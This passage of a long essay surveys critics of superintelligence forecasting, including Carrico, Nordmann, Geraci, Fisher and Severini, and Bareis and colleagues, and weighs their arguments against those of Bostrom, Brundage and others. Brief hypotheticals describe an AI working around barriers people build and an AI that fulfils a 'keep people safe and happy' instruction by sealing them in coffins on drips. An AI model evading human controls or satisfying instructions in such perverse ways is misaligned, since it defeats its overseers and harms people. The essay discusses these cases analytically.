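Even as an account of the excitement, the table fits some forecasters better than others. Kurzweil promises all three. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn about a machine that could be enormously powerful and not good at all, so the last row does not describe what they expect. Carrico allows for this by saying that believers speak in tones of ecstasy or dread.

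Carrico explains the dread of superintelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, an essay on the literary website boundary 2. He argues that after generations of "serial failure", some champions of AI stopped promising that it would arrive soon and began warning that superintelligence would end human history, which distracted people from the failures. This may be true of some people, but the idea is older than most of the disappointments. Good published his paper in 1965, when AI researchers were still confident, and he was already concerned about whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

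### Opponents, posthumans and members

Three of the seven distinctions concern people more than forecasts. Carrico coins the word "supernative" for conservatives who want to protect a fixed human nature from biotechnology. He thinks they have a good deal in common with their apparent opponents, the transhumanists. In his view, both groups accept extravagant forecasts at face value and assume that some authority may decide what a proper human being is, whatever individual patients want. His example is Lewis, who feared a future elite that could engineer human nature and so, in Carrico's view, believed the engineers' boasts.

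Carrico also separates posthumanism from transhumanism. Transhumanists imagine an upgraded kind of person. The posthumanism he prefers is a critical examination of the history of humanism, whose supporters spoke of universal humanity while excluding most people from its benefits.

His sixth distinction, between discourses and subcultures, matters more for the dispute about superintelligence. Transhumanism is a set of arguments that anyone can read and assess, but it is also a set of groups with members, donors and dues. A close reading of the arguments may therefore feel like an insult to people whose friendships and identity depend on them. Carrico thinks this makes such groups bad at foresight, because members who change their minds about the future risk losing their place in the group. That is plausible, and it also applies to political parties and academic departments.

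### The open future

Carrico cares most about the last distinction, between "futurity" and "The Future". He uses "futurity" for the openness of the present, which exists because many different people share the world and nobody can foresee everything they will do. "The Future" is his term for a picture that one group draws from its own hopes and fears and then presents as everybody's destination. He compares it to a funhouse mirror, which shows people a distorted image of their own present.

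Carrico takes the idea of openness from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that each birth brings someone new into the world and that each public action is likewise a beginning, with consequences nobody can know in advance. She distinguished political power, which people have when they act together, from the force they gain through instruments. Carrico thinks futurologists confuse the two and treat freedom as having stronger tools. In a Twitter thread, Carrico (2016) described futurology as a genre that reassures elites by making history look coherent and consoles mortal people by giving history a destiny.

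Someone can agree with much of this and still want a forecast, just as a town council that values open debate also needs to know whether the river will flood. Carrico's answer appears in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, a sympathetic introduction, though it describes his style as harsh. He writes that if anything remotely like these technologies did arrive, it would come out of piecemeal struggles over day-to-day questions, and futurologists arguing years in advance would not have clarified any of them.

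Carrico's advice depends on change being slow enough for piecemeal struggles. If machine intelligence improves over many decades, people can argue about each step as it comes, and the advice is sensible. In an intelligence explosion like the one Good and Yudkowsky describe, most of the change comes in a short burst, and anyone who waits to take part in the politics may be too late to influence the important decisions. Carrico cannot use his picture of gradual politics against the forecast, because the pace of change is part of what is in dispute.

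### Citations and pseudo-experts

In blog posts from April 2009, Carrico questioned the credentials of the movement's authorities, including Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. He argued that scientists outside their circle did not take them seriously, at least on the claims that mattered. He told his opponents to consult a citation index, which counts how often academic authors refer to a work, and reminded them that a bestseller is not a scientific consensus. He added that people who make extraordinary claims have to persuade skeptics with evidence the skeptics can accept. In the 2013 essay, he wrote that faith in long-term predictions brings "unearned attention and money" to "gurus and pseudo-experts".

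The qualification about "the claims that mattered" is useful because Moravec was a respected roboticist. That was a reason to trust him on how robots see, but a much weaker reason to trust him on the future of humanity.

The citation index is a poorer test than Carrico suggests. Bostrom's *CV* reports more than 31,000 academic citations, a great many for a philosopher, so Bostrom would pass on the raw number alone. But authors also cite work to attack it, and Bostrom has written on many subjects besides machine intelligence. A proper test would count how often AI researchers relied on Bostrom's forecasts in particular, and even that would measure acceptance rather than accuracy.

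Carrico's standard also applies to him. His claim in the 2013 essay that brains resemble glands far more than computers is about biology, and his training in rhetoric is not evidence for it. That training is a better reason to listen to him on how texts persuade.

Carrico is milder about Bostrom than his general tone suggests. On his blog he counted Bostrom among several genial intellectuals who often had interesting things to say, and thought him the sanest of the singularity's prominent supporters. He added that England has an attractive tradition of putting up with eccentric thinkers. In the 2013 essay, he lists the organizations Bostrom helped to found or run: the World Transhumanist Association, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (which closed in April 2024, as *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts). He says each was less openly transhumanist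 than the one before, but their concerns stayed much the same. He grants that quite a lot of Bostrom's work is philosophically interesting, and asks whether readers shouldn't also treat it as ideology, a signal to fellow members, and promotion for these organizations.

Carrico does not say in these passages that Bostrom's Oxford post was undeserved or that it misled anyone. The IEET, the institute they had both belonged to, does confirm that respectability was one of its aims, so Carrico was not imagining the effort. Looking back on its work on rights, the IEET says it wanted to focus on "legitimating the technoprogressive approach to human enhancement" within bioethics. That work concerned enhancement, not AI, and trying to get a hearing for one's views is normal academic behavior.

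### Replies from transhumanists

Carrico used the phrase "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance" as ridicule, but Michael Anissimov, who worked with Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, accepted it as a description. He replied that it perfectly summed up what people want and need, and that all three seemed inevitable as long as civilization kept advancing and avoided disaster.

Carrico answered with a dilemma. If the three goals only mean better medicine, software and manufacturing, almost everybody already supports them and nobody needs a movement. If they mean something else, the movement cannot claim the credibility of ordinary science. But the goals could also be extensions of ordinary research that most researchers are not yet pursuing. Trying to build a machine with general intelligence is a different project from fixing a word processor, even though both involve writing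 software. Carrico's argument would have been stronger if he had asked what evidence there was that the more ambitious project could work.

Anissimov also asked how talk of friendly AI could possibly help oil companies or arms manufacturers, and remarked that the movement's ideas would not spread if they were as hollow as Carrico said. Carrico had answered the first question many times, arguing that talk of intelligent machines lets their owners escape blame. For example, he objects when people blame the 2008 financial crash on inscrutable trading programs, because bankers had chosen to use the programs and regulators had let them. This point about responsibility is serious, and it holds whether or not superintelligence is coming.

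Carrico deserves credit for seeing that the ideas might spread, as they did. In P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he says he takes transhumanists seriously because of their "disproportionate and deranging influence" on public debate. Hollow ideas often spread, so the growth of that influence proves very little for either Carrico or Anissimov, though Anissimov's reasoning would treat it as evidence that the ideas were not hollow.

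In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2009) agrees that exaggeration, absolutes and determinism are nonsensical and harmful, but denies that transhumanism depends on them. He argues that religion can do without absolutes, since some believers worship a God who is still progressing, and that transhumanism can too. He adds that transhumanism would still be more than Carrico's own politics of universal health care and personal choice, because it would keep an aesthetic and a myth that move people who would otherwise do nothing.

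Cannon's reply counts against Carrico's claim that all transhumanism is superlative, since Cannon is a transhumanist who rejects the exaggerations. But it is an odd defense of the forecasts. Cannon expects something like transhumanism to outlast "eloquent moderation" because religious attitudes endure where others fail. If he is right, people may go on believing a forecast long after the evidence weighs against it, which is close to Carrico's complaint.

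### Can a critique of rhetoric refute a forecast?

A reader of *Superlative Church* complained in the comments that Carrico had never explained exactly why the transhumanists' predictions were wrong. Another reader replied that, as he understood Carrico, the predictions might come true but did not justify such fervor. Carrico himself commented that he saw "no respectable work" suggesting that superintelligent machines would come soon enough to deserve much attention. This claim about the evidence could have refuted the near-term forecasts if he had supported it by going through the research, but he mostly did not, because he thought that was the wrong debate to have.

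A belief can work like a faith and still be true. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the rocket equation in 1903, also held a mystical philosophy in which every atom can feel and humanity's destiny lies in space. The equation is correct, and engineers use it without sharing his mysticism.

Discovering why people believe superintelligence is coming can still change what an outsider should believe. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence by 2060, then learns that a large group of clever people is sure of it. If such people are three times as likely to be sure when it is coming as when it is not, her odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43 percent. But suppose Carrico then persuades her that they would be just as sure either way, because the belief comforts them and holds their group together. She should then return to 20 percent, but go no lower, because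 their confidence is not evidence for or against superintelligence by 2060.

Carrico's critique therefore matters most where readers have to rely on a forecaster's judgment. Bostrom's hopes could easily have affected his "wild guess" of fifteen years for brain science, but not his multiplication of neurons by synapses, which anyone can repeat.

It is harder to say what would count against Carrico's reading. In the same exchange, Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist with thirty years in information technology, said he was confident that real AI would be developed relatively soon, but that he hated programs that corrected his writing and always switched the feature off. This looks like a small counterexample to Lanier's claim, because Prisco's belief in AI had not spoiled his judgment of software. Carrico called the remark about AI a "declaration of faith" and said Prisco was showing exactly the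 behavior Lanier had predicted. When Prisco objected to expressions like "Robot God", Carrico took that as confirmation too, since he had said believers would mistake criticism for persecution. In the 2013 essay, he writes that it is usually "neither here nor there" if futurologists reject his account of them.

Literary critics often work this way, with some reason, because authors do not always understand their own books. But Carrico also makes claims about how living people think, and those could be tested. Someone could compare the software written by programmers who expect human-level AI with the software of those who do not, or check whether forecasters change their minds. Carrico said in 2007 that the movement's vision had stayed essentially the same for two decades, yet Yudkowsky had gone from wanting to hurry superintelligence to fearing it, and Bostrom had reported in 2005 that general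 AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. Believers who only wanted comfort would probably not have adopted a more frightening view or reported such slow progress.

Some of Carrico's claims rule out any evidence against them. In *You Need A Singularity Like You Need A Black Hole*, Carrico (2014) repeats his aphorism that "artificial intelligence" is "always" a misrecognition of relations among intelligent humans using computers. Another of his aphorisms is that the Turing test "only tests us", meaning that people who mistake a program for a person have become less intelligent. On this view, no machine's performance could count as intelligence.

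Carrico defends the view with the example of a bulldozer that rolls into a crowded street after its driver passes out. He says it is extremely dangerous, but calling it intelligent would not help anyone understand the danger. That is true of a bulldozer, which will stop at a strong enough wall. But if a machine looked for a way around each wall that people built, they would need to work out what it was aiming at in order to stop it. Having planned for this behavior would matter much more than whether they called it intelligence.

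The word "always" also undermines the argument from AI's failures. Carrico mentions these failures repeatedly, and they are among the few pieces of ordinary evidence he offers against the forecasts. But failures are informative only if success was possible, and if Carrico would have refused to recognize any machine as intelligent, whatever it did, he cannot treat the absence of intelligent machines as evidence of what engineers can build.

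## Technology studies: what forecasts do before they come true or fail

Carrico accused futurologists of promoting themselves and consoling their readers, and he mostly declined to argue about whether their forecasts were true. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) often set that question aside too, but for the practical reason that nobody can check a forecast about 2045 until then. Meanwhile, investors back companies, students choose careers and legislators write bills because of what they expect. STS scholars therefore study the effects of believing a forecast, which they can trace in budgets, laws and the minutes of meetings.

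An American law from 2003 shows how a forecast can affect policy regardless of whether it is accurate. Congress was deciding how much to spend on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, and it invited Kurzweil to speak in favor. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2010) reports that legislators wrote concerns about hyperintelligent machines into the final act, and that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. Many scientists and companies also wanted the money, so the bill might have passed without Kurzweil, but the final act still included concerns based on a forecast about machines that did not exist.

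### How the "if" drops out

The best-known STS argument against this kind of forecasting comes from Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher and historian of science. In *If and Then* (2007), he attacked what he called speculative ethics, moral debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were already on its way. He wrote mainly about brain implants and life extension, but his examples include AI.

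Nordmann objects to a kind of reasoning in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". It starts with a harmless conditional claim that if a certain technology came, we would face a certain problem. This can be true even if the technology never comes. People then suppose, for the sake of discussion, that the technology exists, and consider in detail who would suffer and what the law should say. Because preparation takes time, the problem starts to look urgent. They end up saying that we face the problem and must act now, though no one has offered evidence that the technology will come.

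One of his examples is the proposal that if machines gain more and more agency, countries must change their criminal codes to hold machines responsible. Suppose a committee of lawyers had taken this up in 2007. One member says that if machines came to act on their own decisions, lawmakers would have to decide who is guilty when they do harm. Another asks whether a court could punish a machine by erasing it, and a third drafts a clause. After a year the committee has a detailed position on robot defendants, but nobody has asked an engineer whether such machines are likely. Meanwhile banks are using software to turn down loans, and the committee has not discussed who is responsible for the software's mistakes.

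Nordmann thinks exponential graphs are the most persuasive way of dropping the "if" from a forecast. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralyzed patients spell out words by concentrating. The patients managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, about four years later. According to the draft, "assuming a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020.

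The date in the minutes doesn't follow from either reading of "a similar rate". Ordinary speech runs at about 150 five-letter words a minute, which is 6,000 bits a minute at eight bits a letter. If the speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, patients would have reached that level around 2013. If it had instead kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would have been at about 170 bits a minute in 2020.

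Later results partly support each side. In 2023 two American teams used brain implants to decode attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early, but not absurdly so. Nordmann's conceptual objection has held up better. He said there was no trend leading from controlling a device to transmitting thoughts, and the 2023 implants picked up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat rather than thoughts.

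Nordmann's argument was weaker when he made his own claim about the pace of technology. His *Singular Simplicity* (2008), a magazine article for engineers, called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". *What Singularity?*, a response from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, quotes Nordmann, who was born in 1956, as saying that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. One man's impression of his own lifetime is no better evidence than the graphs he distrusts, and probably worse.

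Nordmann also criticizes Bostrom, who wrote in a 2006 essay that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away seems at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objects that this treats uncertainty as equal probability. He also thinks it puts the burden of proof on the doubters, much as creationists do when they demand absolute proof from biologists. The first objection is unfair, since Bostrom was comparing two confident assumptions, and a person can reject both without thinking them equally likely. But Nordmann is right that knowing something could happen isn't enough to decide how much attention it deserves.

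He prefers the way people dealt with climate change. Politicians and the public first became convinced that the warming was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then discussed what to do about it. He also doesn't want to ban thought experiments. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceived him about everything, and philosophers have learned a great deal from that thought experiment without believing the demon exists.

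Much of Nordmann's case rests on his claim that ethical concern is scarce, so that devoting it to incredible futures leaves less for the present. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) that speculation is a "red herring", and that ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. If the possible harm is severe enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning recommends preparing for it even at low odds. A 1 percent chance of a billion deaths, for example, has an expected toll of ten million. That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore unlikely disasters altogether, but it depends on the probability estimate. If the forecaster has made up the 1 percent figure, the calculation again treats a hypothetical as if it were established.

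### Promises that people have to keep up

The sociology of expectations, a branch of STS, studies how forecasts affect institutions, whereas Nordmann describes how they affect arguments. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente worked out the basic pattern in the 1990s. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable, which attracts money and then allies, such as companies, universities and journalists, who make plans that depend on the promise. Governments may then create rules or programs. By this stage the promise has become a requirement, so the researchers have to show progress towards it, and anyone who abandons it lets down everyone who joined.

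Kurzweil's Singularity University fits the early part of this pattern well. According to Geraci, it opened on a NASA research campus with money from Google and several entrepreneurs, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program. It used Kurzweil's books as textbooks and offered executives a ten-day course on how technology might transform their industries over the next five to ten years. An executive who reorganizes a company around that forecast then has his own reason to want it to be true.

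This account is more charitable than Carrico's, because it holds even if everyone involved is sincere. It also applies to promises that come true. Advocates of the Human Genome Project promised to sequence the whole human genome in about fifteen years, raised some three billion dollars, built a large international alliance, and announced the result in 2003, two years early. Attracting money and allies is therefore no evidence against a forecast, but it is a reason to be careful about treating all those allies as independent witnesses, since many of them joined because of the same promise.

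Promises can also move from one technology to another. Nordmann recalls that people who hoped to live forever once relied on cryonics, the freezing of bodies for future revival, and that few outsiders took them seriously. Later they attached the same hope to nanotechnology, which governments were funding, and the hope became respectable enough for ethicists to debate.

### Ancient apocalypses and robot books

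Carrico and Scaruffi both said that these forecasts resemble religion, which may help explain why they recruit people so well. Geraci examined the resemblance by comparing ancient apocalyptic writings with popular science books. The ancient writings included the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and three Jewish texts known as 1 Enoch, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. The popular science books were chiefly *Mind Children* and *Robot* by Hans Moravec and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near* by Kurzweil. Geraci calls the outlook of the modern books "Apocalyptic AI".

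Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) sets out the four elements of apocalypticism. In this view, first, the world is divided into good and bad, which for Moravec and Kurzweil are mind and body. Second, people are miserable now, because brains learn slowly and bodies die. Third, a glorious new world will soon replace this one. Fourth, people will enter that world in a new form. Paul's readers expected incorruptible bodies in God's kingdom, while Moravec's can expect to live as software in a universe of computation. Geraci also finds the same two stages in Revelation and Moravec's work. Revelation has a thousand-year reign on Earth before the final transformation, and Moravec has a comfortable age of robot servants before machines take over the cosmos.

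The match is close for these books, and some of the details are hard to explain in any other way. Moravec and Kurzweil both discuss computers resurrecting the dead, for example, which nothing about faster chips implies. But Geraci also says that the modern beliefs result from the ancient ones. Resemblance alone cannot establish that, because anyone who expects a great improvement will describe a bad present, a change and a better future, as revolutionary pamphlets and diet advertisements do.

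His evidence for a religious cause is a comparison with Japan. In the early days of industrial robots, Japanese factories often had Shinto priests bless the new machines. The engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, although he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would become conscious. Japanese writers gave robots a place in religion without expecting them to end the world. The comparison shows that people can work on robots without adopting an apocalyptic view. It is fairly weak proof that Christianity produced that view in America, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

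Geraci is careful not to overstate how far the ideas had spread. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the books, but he recruited respondents partly through a hobbyist website, so they may not be typical. The forecasts seem to have influenced how the public and policymakers imagined robots more than how engineers built them.

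The comparison is most useful for separating the parts of a forecast. Uploading, resurrection and cosmic destiny have long religious histories, so a reader has reason to ask for separate evidence for each. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any of them. Geraci does not claim to have refuted it, and says the promises matter because they shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible".

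Syed Mustafa Ali argues that the analysis in Geraci's book misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson included Ali's essay in their symposium and call his criticism a "powerful remonstrance".

### How AI came to seem inevitable

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a short statement, signed by many prominent researchers, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the experts' alarm while proposing new measures. The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think he missed a deeper disagreement. Experts differ about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society at all, as well as about whether it would be good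 or bad.

Fisher and Severini argue that knowledge of how AI works cannot settle that second question, because the answer depends on beliefs about history, specifically whether technology as a whole speeds up and will continue to do so. They trace confidence in this acceleration back beyond von Neumann to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalized the rate at which coal output doubled into a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

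They find the same habit in the AI industry, expressed in more modern vocabulary. Altman has written that technological progress follows an exponential curve and that the future it will produce is "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, discusses costs and incentives like a social scientist, but they think he still treats technology as a single force on a predetermined course.

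Fisher and Severini treat Bostrom separately because he rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. They suspect that the surveys reintroduced those arguments. If many respondents had absorbed singularity thinking, averaging their answers would hide its influence and give it "an air of scientific credibility". About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, and in the more recent survey only 31 percent of those invited replied. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller had admitted that people who think the subject is silly may not bother to answer.

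The suspicion is reasonable, but Fisher and Severini do not show that the respondents reasoned from exponential curves. The survey itself allows a rough check, because one of the groups it polled was the hundred most-cited AI researchers, who had no special connection with the conferences. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, against 2040 for people at a conference on AGI. That looks like a real bias of about a decade, but not like a forecast that singularity thinking had created from nothing. (Whether either group was any good at predicting is another matter.)

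Fisher and Severini also overstate Bostrom's claim. They report him as concluding that human-level AI is likely by mid-century, if not "considerably sooner". Bostrom wrote that it had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by then, and might come "considerably sooner or much later". Leaving out "or much later" undermines their example, because those words express the opposite of a belief in inevitability.

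Their most important claim is about competition. A government or company that thinks AGI is certain to arrive will want to get there first, and its rivals will reason the same way. Each then spends more, which makes AGI more likely and seems to confirm the original belief. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. This is a good reason to avoid telling ministers that AGI is inevitable. But belief can only speed up something that is possible, and centuries of competition among European princes to employ alchemists produced no gold.

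Fisher and Severini partly blame universities, where historians and social scientists dismissed questions about the very long run, especially when they came from people in the technology industry. As a result, the debate developed without academic criticism. Fisher and Severini want governments to consult more historians, philosophers and political theorists. This would create more work for scholars like them, but it would also have helped Guterres.

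### Eighty-one papers on AI risk

Academic publication may not impose as much discipline as they hope. Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil (2026), who work in technology assessment in Karlsruhe and Fribourg, tested this in *AI going rogue?*. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and off-topic papers, and read the remaining 81.

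Bareis and colleagues apply Nordmann's argument to this literature and find much of what he complained about. Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, as if the two were rivals. When authors bring in consciousness or self-awareness, they often slide from AI to AGI without explaining how one would become the other. Bareis and colleagues also object to the numbers. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another puts the probability of AGI within a few years at 5 percent. The critics think such figures sound objective and turn their authors into "experts" on events nobody has observed.

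This criticism is fair for the 5 percent figure, which hardly any single outcome could refute. It is less fair for numbers in general, since readers can check a published date later, as they could with Bostrom's 1998 hardware forecast. Forecasts without numbers may sound more modest, but they are also harder to prove wrong.

Most strikingly, Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, investment and politics that any future AI would depend on. However, forecasters who study those things often publish outside the journals in the two databases. Forethought, for instance, takes chip design and production into account. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses part of the field, and suggest that it misses many of the critics too.

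They conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence does not establish this, because it shows only that many of the 81 papers argue badly, and a badly argued claim can still be true. They also said at the start that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and the same is true of reassuring ones.

### Who pays, and who profits

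Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies promote the AGI story to increase their own value. Critics accuse rich donors of funding the worry about superintelligence because it suits them, and accuse the companies of using their own warnings as advertising.

In a 2023 essay in *Radical Philosophy*, Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, attacks longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. She argues that its rapid rise owes much to donors with technology fortunes, and that it flatters them by directing concern towards people who do not yet exist and away from the economic system that made the donors rich.

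Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, extends the accusation in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence, settlements on Mars and endless growth rest on bad science and give them an excuse to neglect present problems and hold on to power. Becker is persuasive about Mars, where the soil is toxic and the air unbreathable. But people who are wrong about Mars may still be right about AI, so a critic has to refute each plan separately.

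Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, argues that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who the blogger thinks was then living in Chicago. It then won over philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking before technology tycoons took it up. Elon Musk's largest early gift, 10 million dollars for research on AI safety, fits this order because it came after *Superintelligence* was published. Of that money, 1.5 million dollars was to go to a center under Bostrom.

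The reply shows that billionaires didn't invent the worry, but it doesn't answer Crary's point, since donors can choose which existing ideas will grow. If a dozen philosophers each had a theory about what matters most, a rich man might fund an institute for the one that appealed to him. That would explain why the theory is famous, but readers would still have to examine its arguments to judge whether it is right.

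Donors do not always get the conclusions they might like, either. The technology writer James Martin, whose gift helped found Bostrom's institute, also funded and gave his name to a second Oxford institute. Nordmann first presented his critique of speculative ethics at that second institute's 2006 conference.

Grba explains how a company could advertise itself by warning that its product may kill people. A company that warns about AGI implies that it is close to building something immensely powerful, which impresses investors. It can then argue that careless rivals might build AGI badly, so governments should license only the leading companies, including itself. The company looks responsible and gets protection from competition. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose politics are very different from Grba's, says much the same thing. According to Fisher and Severini, he describes some of those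 who warn about AI as opportunists hoping for a government-approved cartel.

(Andreessen's view is awkward for Bareis and colleagues, who name him among the people whose political connections moved the existential-risk agenda to the center of American policymaking. He has spent years trying to do the opposite.)

A 2024 California bill offered a partial test of the claim that large companies warn about AI to get regulation that shuts out smaller rivals. The bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety testing for the most powerful models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. Companies with that motive had a reason to support it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Grba might answer that companies want the prestige of issuing warnings without being bound by rules. That is quite possible, but then both supporting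 and opposing regulation would count as evidence of the same motive.

The accusation also applies only to people with something to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, left his job at Google in the month of the extinction statement because of his fears about AI. Yudkowsky has no product to sell. A skeptical reader should give less weight to a warning from a company that is raising money than to one from somebody who gave up a salary to make it.

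### Doubt can be for sale too

From the 1950s, tobacco companies funded research and publicity that kept the link between smoking and cancer looking uncertain. They did not sell cigarettes by warning about cancer, nor did they have to prove that smoking was safe. The public only had to believe that scientists disagreed. Oil companies and their allies later did something similar with climate change.

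Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), thought that skepticism about superintelligence could serve the same purpose. GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* introduces his 2018 paper as part of an effort to apply lessons from other fields to AI policy. If a government proposed an expensive safety rule, an AI company could oppose it by calling superintelligence science fiction and quoting a few eminent doubters. AI researchers might also play down the danger to protect their funding or reputation. Baum did not accuse existing skeptics of this, and he thought most of them were honest. He was warning about what might happen as profits grew.

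It is hard to settle the dispute by asking who benefits. The same company might tell investors that superintelligence is close and regulators that it is far away. Its interests would explain both statements without showing which was true.

But the comparison with tobacco has a serious weakness. By the 1960s researchers had followed many thousands of smokers and counted the deaths, so people who went on manufacturing doubt were denying what had already been measured. Nobody has measured anything comparable about superintelligence. Someone who doubts it may be right, and calling the doubt "politicized" could become a way to avoid answering it.

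That risk is greater because Baum also wrote a companion paper about misinformation. Baum explains in *October Newsletter* that people find false beliefs hard to give up, so the paper emphasizes stopping misinformation about superintelligence before it spreads. This is sensible where the facts are clear, for example when a journalist misreports what Bostrom wrote. But where experts disagree about the future, somebody would have to decide which side's view counted as misinformation. Baum runs an institute that exists to study catastrophes, so he too has an interest in the answer.

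### A defense from science policy

Not everyone who studies technology and society sides with Nordmann. Miles Brundage reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). He was then at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes, with support from a government-funded project on responsible innovation, and he later worked on policy at OpenAI. He thought the book showed that people can think carefully about the long-term future, and that it had demolished what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis" that everyone may go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence.

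Brundage thought that newspaper critics kept missing Bostrom's point. They listed things AI could not yet do, whereas Bostrom was saying that highly intelligent machines might be decades away but that making them safe could take decades too. This argument is conditional and does not treat the arrival of such machines as certain. Preparing for them can still be reasonable, just as someone who may or may not have children can reasonably start saving for their education.

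He also argued that the book would be useful even if no superintelligence ever appeared. Bostrom explains that a machine may do what people ask rather than what they wish they had asked. His colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy, and therefore seals everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Designers of much weaker systems also have to worry about instructions that a machine can satisfy in the wrong way.

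Brundage conceded that the book "hardly settles the issue" of whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and he quoted three people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who doubted Bostrom's account of one. He found that none of Bostrom's better ideas for controlling a superintelligence was detailed enough to use soon. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but says little about which technologies these are or how to do this. He wants rival AI projects to collaborate, but does not explain how to persuade competing companies to invest in one another. His principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity adds little to what scholars of technology had been saying for years.

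These concessions leave Brundage closer to Nordmann than his title suggests. He remarks that AI already affected billions of people every day, and that governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence arrived. He shows that Bostrom reasoned carefully about a possibility. But a careful argument can still have a false premise, and Brundage says the most important premise, an intelligence explosion, is an open question.

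### When companies start building it

When Nordmann wrote in 2007, he could treat human-level AI as a remote speculation, and few large funders were paying anyone to build it. That had changed by 2024, when Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that people in policy circles often dismissed AGI as a dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the big companies pursued it as "an entirely serious goal". Fisher and Severini quote her testimony to explain how far the two groups' views had diverged.

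Nordmann himself proposed that people can recognize reasonable extrapolations without studying the imagined future, for example by checking whether the scenarios "underwrite currently funded research". An ethicist can ignore life extension by tiny robots, but if a laboratory receives money today because it treats human cells as machines to repair, its vision is open to criticism today. Superintelligence now easily meets that standard, since companies raise and spend enormous sums in its name.

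A forecast can pass the test without being true. Governments have funded research on fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet supplied a city with electricity. Funding is a reason to examine a vision, including whether the research can achieve it.

The "if" in the forecast of an intelligence explosion combines four conditions. Machines must be able to write software, they must be able to do AI research, each improvement must make the next one come quickly enough, and the process must continue well past human ability. Scaruffi thought that even the first condition was remote, but machines can now write software, so Nordmann's objection no longer applies to it. The objection still applies to anyone who treats all four conditions as settled because the first has been met. The claim that each improvement speeds up the next needs its own evidence.

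The complaint about scarce attention has weakened more. In 2007, work on superintelligence took time away from studying technologies people were using. Now the subjects overlap. A researcher who tests whether a commercial chatbot misleads its users is studying a present harm and also learning something about how a more capable system might behave. Bengio, whose doubts Brundage quoted in 2015, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and has said the abilities of systems like ChatGPT changed his mind. He was responding to a machine he could use, as Nordmann wanted ethicists to do.

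Subjects that do not overlap still compete for attention. An official who spends a week planning for a machine takeover cannot spend that week on software that rejects loan applications. But the imaginary committee on criminal law would today have to decide whether the developer, the seller or the customer pays when an AI agent does damage, because companies now sell agents that send messages, buy things and change files without a person approving each step. The committee could still leave the punishment of machines for a later year.

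## The case for forecasting superintelligence, and the reply that it cannot be done

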